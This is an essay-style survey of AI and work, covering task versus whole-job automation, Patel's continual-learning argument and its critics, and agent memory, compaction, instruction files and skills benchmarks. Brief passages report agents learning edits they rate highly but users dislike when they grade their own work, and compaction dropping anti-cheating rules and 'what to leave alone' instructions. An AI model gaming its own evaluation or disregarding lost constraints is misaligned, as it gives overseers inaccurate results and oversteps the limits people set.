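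In May 2026, Amodei described the hopeful version, in which AI automates 90% of a job and everyone does the remaining 10%. Gans thinks this can happen, but only if the saved time improves the remaining work and customers want more of the result. If AI makes each analyst ten times as productive and clients buy the same number of reports, the firm needs a tenth as many analysts. Gans also warns that wages become harder to predict once replacing the person completely is a realistic threat.

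Which tasks go first also matters. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two clerical jobs that computers changed. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%. They attribute the difference to how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If software removes the routine part of a job, fewer people can do what is left, and they earn more. If it removes the expert part, more people qualify and pay falls. The analyst would therefore be much better off losing the data cleaning than the forecast.

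Imas adds a reason why firms may especially want to automate the last task in a job. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the $10 million and still pays the worker. If it is the only task left, the firm can stop paying the salary. One reader commented under the essay that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable, then suddenly stop being valuable. Imas's argument is probably the best one for expecting a jump in value once AI can do a whole job, and it doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's claim that drop-in workers will be easy to integrate. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that firms may adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly.

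But the jump in the firm's saving and the focus mechanism work against each other. The firm wants to eliminate the last salary just when the work it pays for is most valuable. Imas uses the example of a long-haul truck driver, whose job is mostly driving, with little else to focus on. A management consultant has seven or eight tasks that support each other. Imas thinks the driver is in more danger, although the usual exposure measures rank the two the other way round.

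### Whether the tasks come apart

So far the analyst has handed over tasks without trouble. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu think the handover is often the expensive part. They point out that employers pay for jobs, and that a job is a bundle of tasks that may cost a lot to separate. They call a bundle weak if AI can take over some of its tasks cheaply and strong if it can't. In a strong bundle AI still helps, but the person goes on selling the whole service and keeps most of the revenue.

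In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano compares travel agents with accountants. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment in the trade is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who stayed moved to expensive, personalised trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. An accountant's tasks are harder to separate, because the accountant interprets the law for a particular client, signs the audit and is legally responsible for it. A well-known 2013 study gave accountants a 94% probability of automation, but the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors.

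Bundles can be strong because nobody knows which task will come next. A customer who calls about a small bug may turn out to have a serious problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Wu spent time with a Chinese customer-service firm that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that switching constantly between AI and people would take too much coordination. Doing one task can also make a person better at another. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. And when AI drafts a document that a person signs, it may be hard to tell who made a mistake, so banks and regulators want one person to answer for the whole document.

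Strong bundles, where tasks are expensive to separate, seem at first to support the whole-job view, because an agent that takes the entire job has nothing to hand back, which gives it an advantage over a collection of tools. Garicano draws the opposite conclusion because authority is part of what holds these jobs together. A manager settles disputes that no contract foresaw, using knowledge that colleagues won't write down because it would weaken their bargaining position. The firm can fire the manager, and a client can sue. AI could in principle gain a similar standing, he says, but the courts and licensing bodies that give it to people took centuries to build. So the jobs where a drop-in worker would have the biggest advantage over separate tools may also be the last ones a firm could give it. That seems right for the manager and for the accountant who signs an audit, but less convincing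 for the many office workers whose supervisor already answers for what they do.

Someone also has to check what AI produces. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) build their model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* around this checking. When AI does a single step, a person has to check the result. But when AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, each result can go straight into the next step, and a person checks only the last one. In their example, a data scientist asks AI for a draft report. The AI finds the data, runs the analysis and writes the draft, and the data scientist checks only the draft.

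Suppose AI can do five of the analyst's ten tasks and succeeds 95% of the time on each. Each check takes the analyst an hour, and if the work fails, the AI starts again and the analyst checks again. Doing the five tasks by hand takes 20 hours a week. If human tasks separate the five, each needs its own check, and the analyst spends an average of about 5.3 hours a week on them. If the five come one after another, a single check covers them all. All five succeed together 77% of the time, so the analyst spends an average of 1.3 hours. An exposure measure would give both versions of the job the same score.

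Leaving a task in the AI's chain can also save time even when the analyst does that task better. Suppose the middle task of the five takes the analyst only half an hour, while AI gets it right 80% of the time. On its own, the task should stay with the analyst, because checking the AI's attempt would take longer than doing the work. But giving it to the analyst would split the chain in two and add another check, bringing the total to about 2.7 hours, compared with about 1.5 hours if AI does it.

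Long chains are worthwhile only when AI is reliable enough. With these numbers, the firm should check every task separately if AI succeeds less than half of the time, and should run all five as one chain only if it succeeds more than about 75% of the time. A somewhat better model may therefore change very little until it crosses such a threshold, when the firm reorganises the work. Demirer and colleagues suggest this is one reason new technologies often disappoint at first and bring gains later.

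Demirer and colleagues tested the idea by matching lists of occupational tasks with data on what people use Anthropic's models for. AI does neighbouring steps together far more often than would happen by chance. A given type of step is also more likely to go to AI in a workflow where AI does the steps around it. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI does less where those steps are further apart. The researchers had to use a language model to put many of the tasks in order, but they got similar results with business processes that practitioners had ordered. The evidence is only correlational, since firms didn't rearrange their work at random, but it fits the model well.

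The model's most doubtful assumption is that checking a long chain takes no more effort than checking its last step. This may be true of software with good automatic tests, but Tawil's financial manager, who wants to work through a model to understand its assumptions, would have to check much more.

Where the assumption does hold, chains weaken the case for the drop-in worker. An agent that did all ten of the analyst's tasks at 95% reliability would need about 1.7 hours of checking a week. Even if the agent kept no memory of last week's report, the firm would get nearly all of the saving, as long as the analyst could recognize a good report.

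AI may also make it easier to pass work between people. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI can change which tasks belong to which job even if it automates none of them and only reduces the context lost at each hand-off. For example, good notes about the client could let a different person hold each conversation. According to Demirer and colleagues, it is unclear whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower, because it reduces the skill a broad job needs but also makes the job easier to divide.

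### Why reorganising takes so long

All of this requires firms to change how they work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why that is slow. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. New methods can arrive every few months, but a company still has to fit the products into its work and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. They compare this to electricity, where factory owners gained little from just replacing the steam engine with a motor and saw large gains only after they redesigned the buildings and the work. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and supervising what AI does.

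Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker would fit into firms as they are already organized and avoid most of that delay, but only in jobs where firms could also transfer responsibility to it and trust it without building new ways to check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger case in medicine or auditing. In software, where tests are easy to run and mistakes are often easy to undo, their comparison with electricity already seems to underestimate the pace of change.

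Narayanan doubts that tasks are even the right unit. Willison (2025) quotes him observing that radiologists' numbers were growing although, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which they beat AI. He suggested that most people would deny that automating a list of well-defined tasks could automate their own job, but readily believe it of jobs they know less well. Garicano gave a simpler explanation in a talk that Princeton summarised. He said that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide the hard cases, and that these tasks belong to one strong bundle. Both could be right, but Narayanan's explanation is a bigger problem for anyone calculating a job's value from a list of tasks. If the analyst's ten tasks leave out something important, automating all ten would still not replace the analyst.

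### When each view holds

The value of automating only some of a job's tasks depends on how much of the product people want. Suppose ten clients each want one report a week and will never want more. Without AI, the firm needs ten analysts. If AI does nine of the tasks at no cost, one analyst can talk to all ten clients, and the firm saves nine salaries. A drop-in worker would save only one more. When demand is fixed like this, the task view is right, and weak links don't matter much because nobody wants the extra output they prevent.

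Now suppose clients would order a thousand reports a week if they were cheap enough. The firm can hire more analysts, but every report still needs four hours of an analyst's time, so its cost can't fall below a tenth of a weekly salary. An agent that could also talk to the client would cut the cost to that of computing. The whole-job view holds if demand is high at prices between those two levels. This is more plausible for software or research than for audits, which companies buy because the law requires them.

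The task view also depends on the client conversations being separable from the other nine tasks. If the analyst has to do the forecast personally in order to discuss it, one person can't serve ten clients, and the firm saves much less. Even when the tasks are easy to separate, a small firm with one analyst has a similar problem, because it can't employ a tenth of a person. It saves nothing on the salary until AI can do the whole job, unless it can find other useful work for the analyst or buy the four hours of work from outside.

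On the whole-job view, an agent must be good at the tasks left after the others are automated, compared with a person who can now spend all week on them. The analyst's remaining tasks require knowing what this client meant last time and which of the firm's earlier forecasts the client no longer believes. If the analyst learned that over two years of meetings and never wrote it down, the agent needs some way to learn it too.

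## Why learning on the job may be the missing ability

Patel thinks most office jobs are like the analyst's in this respect. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools to help produce his podcast, and the experience made him push back his forecasts for AI. The tools were useful from the start but got no better with practice. Patel (2025) concluded that this, more than stodgy management, explained why big companies had not rebuilt their work around AI.

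### Patel's argument

His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. An employer can't teach a model this way. In practice, all the employer can change is the text the model receives.
3. Text can't carry most of what people learn from practice.
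4. So models may do many of the tasks in a job, but they can't work as employees.

Patel knows that a company can also train a model further. He doesn't think this comes close to how his video editors learn, because they noticed things and thought about them, and nobody had to build a training course for each part of their work.

Without the third step, a long enough prompt would solve the problem. Patel defends this step with an example. A child learns the saxophone by blowing, listening to the sound and adjusting. Suppose instead that each student gets one attempt, and when she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. Patel says nobody will learn to play this way, however good the notes become. He was still using the example in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the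 Era of Continual Learning*.

The example is persuasive about playing the saxophone, which depends on breath and muscle, but less so about office work, partly because all of the students are beginners. A professional saxophonist who stands in for a sick colleague can read the music and a few notes about the band and play acceptably the same night, though the band would still prefer its regular player. A capable model with good notes seems closer to the stand-in than to the students, so an employer who uses one loses whatever a regular would do better, which matters a lot in some jobs and little in others.

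Patel also says that after Claude Code had summarised a long session, it would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. But somebody could have written that reason down in a sentence. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests doing what programmers already do and putting the reason in a code comment, where the model will see it before changing anything.

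Mowshowitz doubts the saxophone example too. He argues that a model can read hundreds of thousands of words of notes, look up far more and write its own tools, and that its teacher can restart it from exactly the same state as many times as necessary. Patel also writes essays with a model, which gets good after he corrects a few paragraphs and then forgets. Mowshowitz would simply start each session with a set of earlier corrections.

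Patel estimates that under 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. The estimate follows from his conclusion, but he doesn't calculate it. He expects that even with better data on each task, little would change for firms. Mowshowitz thinks firms would instead reorganize work around what the models could do. Both could be right about the same firm at different times, because reorganizing work takes years.

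### What people learn at work

Employers pay for experience, and a study of customer-support staff gives some idea of what that experience consists of. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed staff whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies while they dealt with customers. With its help, new staff soon performed like colleagues who had been there longer, but the most skilled staff gained little.

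This seems to count against Patel's third step. Software had extracted from old conversations part of what support staff normally learn over months, and it passed this on to newcomers as text. The result also supports the task view, because the company got the gain while people kept the jobs.

But the assistant learned from the records of many people who did the same work, mostly in writing and with results the company could measure, rather than by doing the job itself. When the company releases a new product, somebody has to work out good answers about it before software can pass them on. A video editor who works for one host leaves much less of a record, since nobody can tell from a finished cut which alternatives the editor rejected or why. The study therefore counts against Patel's argument where large groups of people do similar written work, but hardly at all for his own editors.

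Some of what those editors know is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea famous, gave the example of recognising a face, which people can do without being able to say how. Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for an agent that relies on notes, because nobody can fully write it down. It is much less of a problem for training. Software learned to recognise faces very well from examples, without anyone explaining how people do it. So tacit knowledge supports Patel's doubts about notes. An employer with enough examples could get around the problem by training a model, but most employers don't have many examples of any one thing.

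Research on firm-specific skill supports him more directly. The economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which make a worker more productive anywhere, from skills that are useful only at one firm. Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano found evidence of the second kind among heart surgeons who operated at several hospitals during the same period. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently done there, while operations at other hospitals made no clear difference. Presumably the surgeons were getting to know the nurses, the anaesthetists and the local routines. If even heart surgery depends on this, a model with excellent general training will probably miss something at every new employer. But hospitals let these surgeons operate before they had learned the local routines, so their general skill was already valuable. A drop-in worker likewise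 doesn't have to know everything on its first day.

People are also expensive to teach, which Patel's comparison leaves out. Mowshowitz points out that many employees cost more than they produce for years, and that an American doctor needs college, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency. He got an estimate from Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little less than half of the learning on the job. A model's estimate is poor evidence for the exact ratio, but he is right that teaching people is expensive. Patel's hundred hours is only two and a half weeks of full-time work. If a firm spent as much on a specialised model as it spends on a new professional, and had the model pass anything unusual to a supervisor, it might get results much better than five out of ten.

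But somebody would have to organise all of this. An employee picks up most of the local knowledge just by being there, with little planning by the employer.

### Training the skills in advance

Patel developed this point in another essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build simulated workplaces, where models practised using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel thought this spending was hard to square with a belief that human-level AI was close. People don't go through a special training phase for every piece of software they might one day use. He argued that practising Excel in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

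Patel quotes Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who compares this way of training models to the old expert systems. Companies used to pay experts to help turn their thinking into a program. Now they pay doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and train a model to imitate them. Patel sees the same thing in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice and do useful work, so the hardware must be good enough. But developers still have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

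Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher said this was a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel agreed, but thought the laboratory employs a person because nobody wants to build a training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task that only this laboratory has.

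Suppose it costs $1 million to train a model in one skill. If the skill is Excel and ten million people use it, the cost is ten cents per user. If the skill is reading one laboratory's slides, the laboratory has to pay the whole million to save somebody a little time each day. Even if the price fell to $10,000 per skill and the biologist's job contained only two hundred such skills, training the model in all of them would cost $2 million, far more than a biologist's salary.

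This is also the best answer to the main objection to Patel, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. In the optimists' version of that objection, which Patel describes elsewhere, models may be only a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples during training, but companies pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. He accepts that this works for browsers and spreadsheets. It doesn't work for skills that only one employer needs, and he thinks those make up more of most jobs than people realize.

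Patel's two options aren't mutually exclusive, though. People go to school for many years and then learn on the job, so a good learner can still benefit from preparation. The spending is also weak evidence of what the companies expect. Patel argues that a company that expected to automate AI research soon wouldn't bother teaching models to make a consultant's slides, but it might do so simply because customers will pay for slides this year.

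### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the June essay but thought Patel had made the gap look like a difference in kind. In his reply, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he guessed that people mostly learn at work by finding out, from a colleague or on their own, that something went well or badly, and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning could work the same way, using comments from the user and the model's own evaluation of its results.

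Greenblatt said current models are worse than people at checking their own work reliably when they are trying to get a good mark, and at sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gets out of each example. Suppose a host complains that a cut removed a pause he liked. A good editor may need to hear this only once to leave similar pauses in other interviews. A model might need hundreds of complaints, more than the host will ever make. If the model marks its own edits instead, it may learn to make edits that it rates highly but the host dislikes. Greenblatt thought models were improving at both.

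He also thought Patel's own problem was easier than it looked. Some simple further training, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably handle the podcast tasks. The AI could run that training itself, but no company offered this as an easy feature. He may well be right about transcripts, but his claim is harder to believe for choosing clips, because what the AI has to learn changes with every guest and the host may not know what he wants until he sees it.

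Greenblatt argued that something other than an inability to learn was holding agents back on most useful tasks. In June 2025 they couldn't match a programmer given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at working independently. Progress in the eighteen months since then supports his argument. Agents now do long programming assignments that were far beyond them, although the weights in these products still don't change with use. Better models therefore delivered a lot of value that, given Patel's argument, people might have expected to require better learning. Greenblatt did allow that learning might be the obstacle in Patel's podcast work, for which Patel is still hiring editors.

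Greenblatt had another reason to doubt that human-like learning would arrive as just one more feature. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 basic operations in a lifetime, and that AI companies would soon do 10^27 in a single training run, the equivalent of more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each example as a person does, using about as much computing, a single run would produce one vastly better than any person. He inferred that AI would either keep learning less efficiently than people or use more computing on each example, and that companies would fully automate AI research before they matched the best human learners. His estimate for the brain is very rough, but the ratio is so large that a tenfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

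An AI company could also make up for slow learning by running many copies of a model. A reader of the December essay described tens of thousands of copies discovering which skills they lack, after which the company builds practice problems and retrains the model. Even if the model needs a thousand times as much experience as a person, it might learn a new job sooner because its copies collect so much experience at once. The reader admitted that this wouldn't teach it to win a war, since it can't practice on a thousand real wars. Learning one host's taste presents the same problem on a much smaller scale. Patel expected the returns to fall quickly even in common jobs. He thought the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, but doubted that the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed.

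Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the comparison with people. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he says the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is now trying to get from the Wright brothers' aeroplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as possible. He thinks language-model systems will learn continually, though not as people do. He also thinks AI doesn't need to be a drop-in replacement for anyone, and that helping people with their work may be the better aim.

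Lambert is surely right that an employer cares about the result and not about how the model gets there. But one result the employer wants is for a correction made in March to still hold in June, for work that looks different. Lambert expects larger models with more context to manage this because they are already good at inferring what a user wants from very little. That would reduce how much a model has to learn about each employer, but it wouldn't help with facts nobody has told the model, or with tastes the host can only express by rejecting things.

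### When the gap might close

Patel framed his forecasts as bets he would take at even odds. For 2028, he chose an agent that could do his small company's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices, and file the forms. For 2032, he chose AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work. He therefore expected agents to manage week-long projects about four years before they could learn like employees, so AI could create a lot of value before it has the ability he considers essential.

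Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that agents would be able to handle a request like "Go do my taxes" by the end of 2026. Patel expected this to take until 2028, because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, and because there is little data on people using computers to train it on. Mowshowitz leaned towards betting that both of Patel's dates were too late. He argued that tax work breaks into small steps that are easy to check, and that human accountants set a low bar, citing his own accountant, who once left out his city tax.

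According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel. He said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If so, letting models learn at work wouldn't be enough, because they would still learn less than people do from the same experience.

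Douglas's forecast period ends in less than four weeks, and by Patel's standard the forecast has failed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from 24 November, Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". Douglas never defined "satisfying", and he might count the notes that agents now keep between sessions. Amodei attached no date to his remark. In December 2025, Patel forecast that some company would release something it called continual learning within the year, and that this would be progress but fall well short of what a person can do. That is fairly close to what has happened. He thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

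Patel has since changed his mind about how fast the rest will come, and has moved closer to the view of one critic, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027*. In reply to the June essay, Kokotajlo put even odds on human-like learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He argued that once AI could write code better than any person, it would speed up AI research, and companies would find a way to give models this ability much sooner than at the present pace. He expected clumsy versions first, with developers retraining a model on recent work every week and then every day.

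In December 2025 Patel found this reasoning "super implausible", because he couldn't see how an automated researcher that lacked a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and to do so by this route. He changed his mind because of mathematics, where AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours without being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks the same persistent search would also work in AI research, because a company can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because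 it used AI in its research.

Patel still says that poor learning makes the models less productive. But if he is right about 2030, his date of 2032 for a 50% chance of models learning on the job is probably too late.

Others are less convinced that faster research will change what models are. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman engineers within a few years. He says this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence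 in 2027.

To improve learning on the job automatically, researchers would first need a good way to measure it. Cindy Wu, who objected to Patel's new forecast, said that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That does test whether a model learns quickly, something people do much better than models. But a video game usually gives the player a score or a defeat within minutes, while a video editor may hear one complaint in a month and has to work out from it what the host will want next time.

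## Memory kept outside the model

An agent with fixed weights can still act on an earlier complaint if something adds that complaint to the model's context at the right moment. Suppose that in March an editing agent cuts a pause after a guest's difficult answer and the host objects. In June, the agent edits a different interview. It will apply the lesson from March only if six steps all succeed.

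1. The agent does the work and receives the objection. If the host just sighs and repairs the cut himself, the agent receives nothing.
2. The harness records the messages, tool requests and tool outputs. The log contains the host's words but not his reasons, unless he gave them.
3. A model condenses the log into a note. "Keep the pause at 41:10" is accurate and useless for any other interview, while "keep all pauses" would spoil most of them.
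4. The harness stores the note, perhaps in place of an older one that was still true.
5. In June, the harness inserts the note into the context window, or the agent searches for it. A search for the new guest's name won't find a note filed under the old one.
6. The model acts on the note. It has to work out what a remark about one pause means for footage it has never seen.

If the lesson had a 90% chance of surviving each step, independently of the others, it would shape the June edit correctly only about 53% of the time. Real systems fail more at some steps than at others. *MemDoctor* (2026) traces the failures of a small system that remembers conversations containing pictures. Retrieval caused 34% of them, writing the memory 18% and updating it 10%. The rest arose when the model composed its answer. Some facts were lost because they were visible in a picture but never written to memory,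 which would be an everyday problem for a video editor.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can run most of this cycle unaided. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, when a user switches the feature on, Codex turns past conversations into files of preferences, recurring workflows and known pitfalls, which it uses in later sessions. Codex skips short-lived sessions, though one of them might contain an important complaint. OpenAI advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in a separate instruction file, so it evidently doesn't expect the memories to be fully reliable.

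### Long windows and their cost

An agent can avoid losing details in a summary by keeping everything in its context window. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a window of 1.05 million tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (2026). At the rate Aschenbrenner assumed for human thought, that window would hold about a month of full-time work, though files and tool outputs fill an agent's window sooner.

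Models have become much better at finding information in long texts. In one test, a model must pick out the right one of eight similar passages. With between 512,000 and a million tokens to search, Astra scored 96.3% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Using that information can be harder than finding it. *Slipstream* (2026) cites earlier measurements of what researchers call context rot, in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the context grew, even though all the relevant information was still present.

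Long contexts are also expensive, because the model has to take account of the whole context at every step. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra. An agent that holds 500,000 tokens in context and makes 100 tool requests processes 50 million input tokens, which would cost $500 at that price. The actual bill should be lower, because OpenAI has separate rates for text stored from an earlier request. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *Unlock Codex 1M Context* warns that once a request passes 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by half for the entire request.

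### What compaction loses

Harnesses therefore often replace a session with a summary before the window is full, a step called compaction. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), compaction removes 90–99% of the tokens, and what the model keeps can vary from run to run.

*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument that no summary can be completely safe. Call a session's history H and its summary C(H). Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same one:

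C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

Suppose that in one history the host approved a cut because it was funny, and in the other because the guest had asked for it. Both summaries record only that he approved it. If the agent later needs to know whether it can restore the footage, the summary won't help. A better model can make better guesses about what will matter, but it still has to guess. *You don't need long context* (2026) points out that a second compaction loses more because it starts from the result of the first.

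How much this harms the work is less clear. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the summary. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across the twelve models that wrote summaries, and 68.5% with the best of them, Claude Opus 5.

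These figures probably exaggerate the damage. The agent could take no more steps than the original run needed, so some of the failures would have been only delays in ordinary use. The coding histories also averaged only 8,800 tokens, short enough that no current agent would need to compress them.

In web research, success fell from 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. In coding, it rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. Research findings exist mostly in the conversation. Progress in coding is saved in the code, so an agent given no summary at the three-quarter mark still finished 71.9% of the coding tasks by picking up the half-finished files. Chen and colleagues also found that some summaries presented tentative evidence as settled fact, and the agent then tended to stop too early.

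In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested much longer assignments, such as rebuilding a program from scratch or reproducing a research paper. For two models with million-token windows, it made little difference whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. They used only a handful of assignments, each run twice, but the coding results fit their explanation, which is that the agent could look up most of what a summary had dropped because the goal never changed and the work was on disk.

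It couldn't look up instructions that existed only in the conversation. The program-building tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of them, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

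That is a problem for anyone who wants a drop-in worker, because much of what a new employee learns is how the boss likes things done and what not to touch. A firm that checks only whether the agent finishes its assignments might not notice the loss for some time.

### Searching the record

Codex can now avoid some of this. With Astra, it can keep notes from one context window to the next instead of repeatedly compressing everything into a single summary. The earlier windows remain searchable, so an agent about to repeat a repair that failed yesterday can look for the test result in old messages and tool outputs, even if its notes don't mention it. OpenAI launched this as an experimental option and planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

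This answers much of the argument in *KVMem*, because the original record is still available when a question comes up, and the agent can decide then what is relevant. But the agent has to think of searching, and it has little reason to look for a rule if it has lost all trace of it.

Salle and colleagues tried a simpler version, saving the full history to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. This did no better than an ordinary summary, and one older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored lower at reproducing papers (about 0.24, down from 0.38). Keeping the record is clearly not enough by itself, though Astra is newer and may well search it better.

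The search method greatly affects accuracy. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested combinations of three ways of writing memories and three ways of searching them, using questions about long conversations. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% across search methods, but varied by only 3 to 8 points across writing methods. Plain chunks of the original conversation worked as well as extracted facts or summaries, or better, and needed no model to write them.

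Keeping the original records also lets a firm throw away its notes and write them again if they get worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), a model's notes helped an agent at first but became less useful as the model kept rewriting them, even though it had correct solutions to work from at every update. Lessons from one task overwrote lessons from another. This looks a lot like catastrophic forgetting, but it happened in plain text, with the model's weights unchanged.

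### Instruction files and skills

When text is too important to leave to a search, programmers put it in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of every session. More than 60,000 public code repositories (project folders) have one. The agent can write this file itself, and AI companies recommend this.

In February 2026, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai published *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, a test of whether these files help. They ran four coding agents with and without the files on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no such file, and on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one.

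| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Average change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 from well-known projects | The agent | −0.5% | +20% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | The agent | −2% | +23% |
| 138 from lesser-known projects | The developers | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the agents' own. The extra cost came largely from agents following the files' instructions. They ran more tests, read more files and used the tools the files mentioned. For example, they used uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

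This is good evidence against having an agent describe a project it can read for itself, but weaker evidence against external memory in general. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the code passed its tests, which often doesn't depend on whether it follows a team's preferences. They also tested a fixed description of the project, whereas a memory should contain what the agent learned by working on it. The agents followed the instructions closely, which is encouraging for an employer who wants corrections to last. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study, which found that context files made Codex agents more efficient.

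Skills are a more elaborate version, in which a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, tells the agent how to do one type of task. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills prepared for the agents raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points in three set-ups. When agents wrote their own, they did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. So text can carry a lot of know-how into a new session, but these agents were poor at writing it. *FinSkillBench* (2026) likewise finds that self-written skills usually don't help at the first attempt, and suggests they might if agents kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks.

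### How Every taught its project manager

Every, a media company that also advises firms on AI, has described what it takes to produce good instructions for part of a real job. Its head of consulting, Natalia Quintero, was spending at least 10 to 15 hours a week on project management, much of it copying information from emails, calendars and meeting transcripts into client dashboards. In January 2026 she and an engineer, Nityesh Agarwal, used Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 to build an agent called Claudie to do this work.

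Agarwal began by asking Quintero for a job description, written as if she were hiring a person. In *How We Built an AI Project Manager Using Claude Code*, he describes going through three designs in two weeks. The first gave Claude a set of short commands, but reading the source data filled the context window before the agent could use the data. The second had one agent assign work to many others, whose detailed reports filled the first agent's context window. Agarwal fixed that by having all the agents save their reports in a shared folder.

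Next he wrote eleven narrow skills, which worked but were fragile and hard for people to maintain. He replaced them with one handbook. Each agent now reads the handbook's opening chapters, which cover the team, the tools and when to ask for help, and then reads the chapters for its own task.

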